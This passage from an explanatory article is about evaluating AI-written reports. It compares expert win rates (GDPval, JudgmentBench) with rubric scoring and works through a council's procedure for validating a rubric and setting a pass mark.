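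Any two experts agreed on the better report in 71.4% of pairs, and the researchers treat this as a practical upper limit for the learned rubrics. That is right only if the experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If each expert instead had the same chance, about 83%, of picking the better report in any pair, two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. A perfect rubric could then match that majority about 92% of the time. The true limit is probably between the two, which leaves more room for improvement than the researchers suggest.

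A learned rubric is also limited by the comparisons it was learned from. Before the experts saw any reports, the researchers removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each question. Training on such close pairs teaches a model to notice fine differences, but it provides few examples of experts rejecting a report for a gross error, so the model's rubrics may not penalise such errors properly. A council using such a rubric should add its own criteria for invented sources and wrong costs.

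### Experts comparing finished work

Some evaluations use no rubric for their main result. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations for tasks based on their real work, such as producing legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Other experts in the same occupation then compared AI systems' work with a professional's, without labels showing who had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

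A win rate measures how often experts judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's, which a rubric score doesn't. The experts can also count strengths and faults that nobody listed in advance. But a win rate doesn't show what to fix, or whether the losing work was slightly worse or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues needed two further exercises to find that out.

The researchers grouped the experts' written reasons for their choices. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow instructions fully, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. The researchers then rewrote GPT-5's instructions to make it check its layouts, which raised its win rate by five percentage points. They could not have identified this improvement from the win rate alone.

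Next, they asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the AI's version was better after all. A win rate counts all of these equally as losses.

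This method is expensive because it takes experts' time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a cheap Gemini model to judge the same kind of work. The model matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

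Comparisons can also reward the wrong thing, but they were more accurate and faster than rubrics in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 51 lawyers evaluated AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some tasks with expert-written rubrics and compared pairs of answers on others. The comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubrics, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. On about three-quarters of the rubric items, answers of different quality got the same points.

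But the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share would leave the comparisons at about 56%, close to the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that length may be part of quality in legal work, so this correction could be too large. They suggest using a rubric to inform a comparison, which is close to what CompareDR does.

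### A procedure for the bus reports

Suppose the council asks several AI systems about its buses and receives 20 reports. It wants a rubric it can also trust on later reports. It first sets aside ten of the 20 at random and works only with the other ten.

Three readers then rank the ten reports as wholes, before anyone scores the parts. They should not be the people who wrote the rubric or who will apply it. In *The Effect of Scoring Order*, Singer and LeMahieu (2011) had teachers score 257 school essays. One group gave an overall score before separate marks, another gave it afterwards, and two more gave only one kind of score. Teachers who gave the overall score first came closer to the scores of the overall-only group. Marking the parts seems to change how people see the whole, and the council wants the readers' view to be independent of its list. Each reader also writes a sentence or two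 explaining the ranking, because the GDPval team learned a lot from such explanations.

One judge model then applies each of the six criteria in a separate call, because this appears to reduce the halo effect. The council uses the same model for every report because judges differ in strictness.

The next step is to compare the two orderings. For five of the ten reports, they might look like this:

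| Report | Main fault | Points out of 20 | Rubric's order | Readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Recommends buses the city can't afford | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| D | Leaves out hybrids | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| A | Wrong cost figure | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Leaves out ridership, hybrids and air quality | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| E | Recommends an option with no evidence | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Five reports make ten pairs, and the part scores and whole judgements put six of those pairs in the same order. Three of the four disagreements involve report C, and the other is between A and B. The council would not see this from the 60% agreement rate alone, so it should look at the individual pairs.

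Someone with access to the city's records now reads the reports in dispute, because a disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. With report C, the readers are right and the rubric lacks a criterion. If the readers had put A above B because they overlooked the wrong cost on page six, the rubric would be right and should stay as it is. The judge model may also have given a wrong verdict, and then the criterion may need clearer wording.

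Part scores and whole judgements sometimes disagree by design. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compares rubric scores with bankers' blind preferences between two AI-written deliverables. In one set of comparisons, the scores matched the bankers' preferences on accuracy much better than their preferences on formatting, because senior bankers had advised giving technical correctness the most weight. The council could likewise decide that a beautifully presented report with a wrong cost should lose, even if readers preferred it.

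It also helps to read a few reports on which the two orderings agree. If the readers and a rubric that doesn't check sources both miss an invented study, comparing the orderings won't reveal it.

The council can now revise the rubric by capping at 10 points any report whose recommendation conflicts with its own figures. A gate that scored C at zero would put it below E, though the readers preferred C. The council also raises the points for the cost figure from five to eight, so B scores 16 and A stays at 15. The new order is D, B, A, C, E, which matches the readers' order.

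That perfect match proves very little, because the council chose both changes to fit these reports. So it uses the old and new rubrics to score the ten reports it set aside, and checks which rubric agrees better with readers who ranked those reports without seeing either rubric. The heavier weight might make agreement worse if, for example, several of those reports get the cost wrong by only 1% and the readers don't mind. If the council revises the rubric again after seeing these results, it needs another set of new reports to test it. The rubric-learning researchers took the same precaution by testing on new questions, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same revisions to choose their thresholds and report their results.

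Ten reports make 45 pairs, but the pairs share reports, so they carry much less information than 45 independent pairs would. The test can therefore show that a revision was a bad mistake, but not that it was a slight improvement.

There are other things to check besides agreement with readers. *RubricCraft* (2026) also scores the same work again to see whether the verdicts hold, and compares the finished rubric with a plain one that a model wrote from the task alone. It warns that a rubric isn't better just because it spreads the scores further apart. For example, when Luan and colleagues removed the criteria that every report passed or every report failed from the financial benchmark described earlier, the gap between the best and worst of ten systems grew from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points, but their order didn't change.

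### The balance for different purposes

A developer choosing between AI systems should rely mainly on blind comparisons of whole reports over many tasks, and use part scores to explain the result. Hwang and colleagues found that a benchmark's scores correlated with experts' preferences at .40 when they averaged each system's results, but at only .25 on individual reports. Averaging cancels out some of the experts' differences in taste, which still affect judgements of a single report. The developer should also check whether the winning system simply writes longer reports.

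When someone will act on a single report, the separate verdicts should come first. The council needs to know that the cost is wrong, even if the report's overall rating is high. One informed reader should then read the whole report to look for faults that aren't on the list. The council shouldn't average that reader's opinion with the verdicts, because a contradiction like the one in report C needs correcting however good the rest of the report is.

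**Giving feedback.** A writer or developer needs the failed criteria together with a reader's view of which failures matter most. Otherwise a fatal fault can go unnoticed among minor ones, as happened with the AI agents whose reviewers raised the right objections. Part scores used for feedback also need to be checked against people's ratings of the same part. Hwang and colleagues found that a judge model's coverage scores agreed with experts' overall preferences on 25% of pairs, and with the same experts' ratings of coverage on 58%.

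To decide whether a report passes or fails, the council needs an absolute standard. Comparing reports can't provide one, since the better of two may still be unusable. Medical schools have a method for setting such a standard. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* describes how an examiner gives each candidate a checklist score and, separately, an overall rating such as "borderline". A regression line then predicts the checklist score of a borderline candidate, and that score becomes the pass mark. At one station in *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, the pass mark was 72.

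The council could ask readers to rate each report as usable, borderline or unusable, and fit a line in the same way. If the line predicts 14 points for a borderline report, 14 is the pass mark. The method needs many reports, so 20 would give only a rough figure. Rubric scores must also rise with the readers' ratings. If they don't, the line is flat and the pass mark is just the average score, a sign that the rubric isn't ready for this use. Even a well-founded pass mark would let report C through on the original rubric, so the council should keep its rule about contradictions and have a person read any report it intends to follow.
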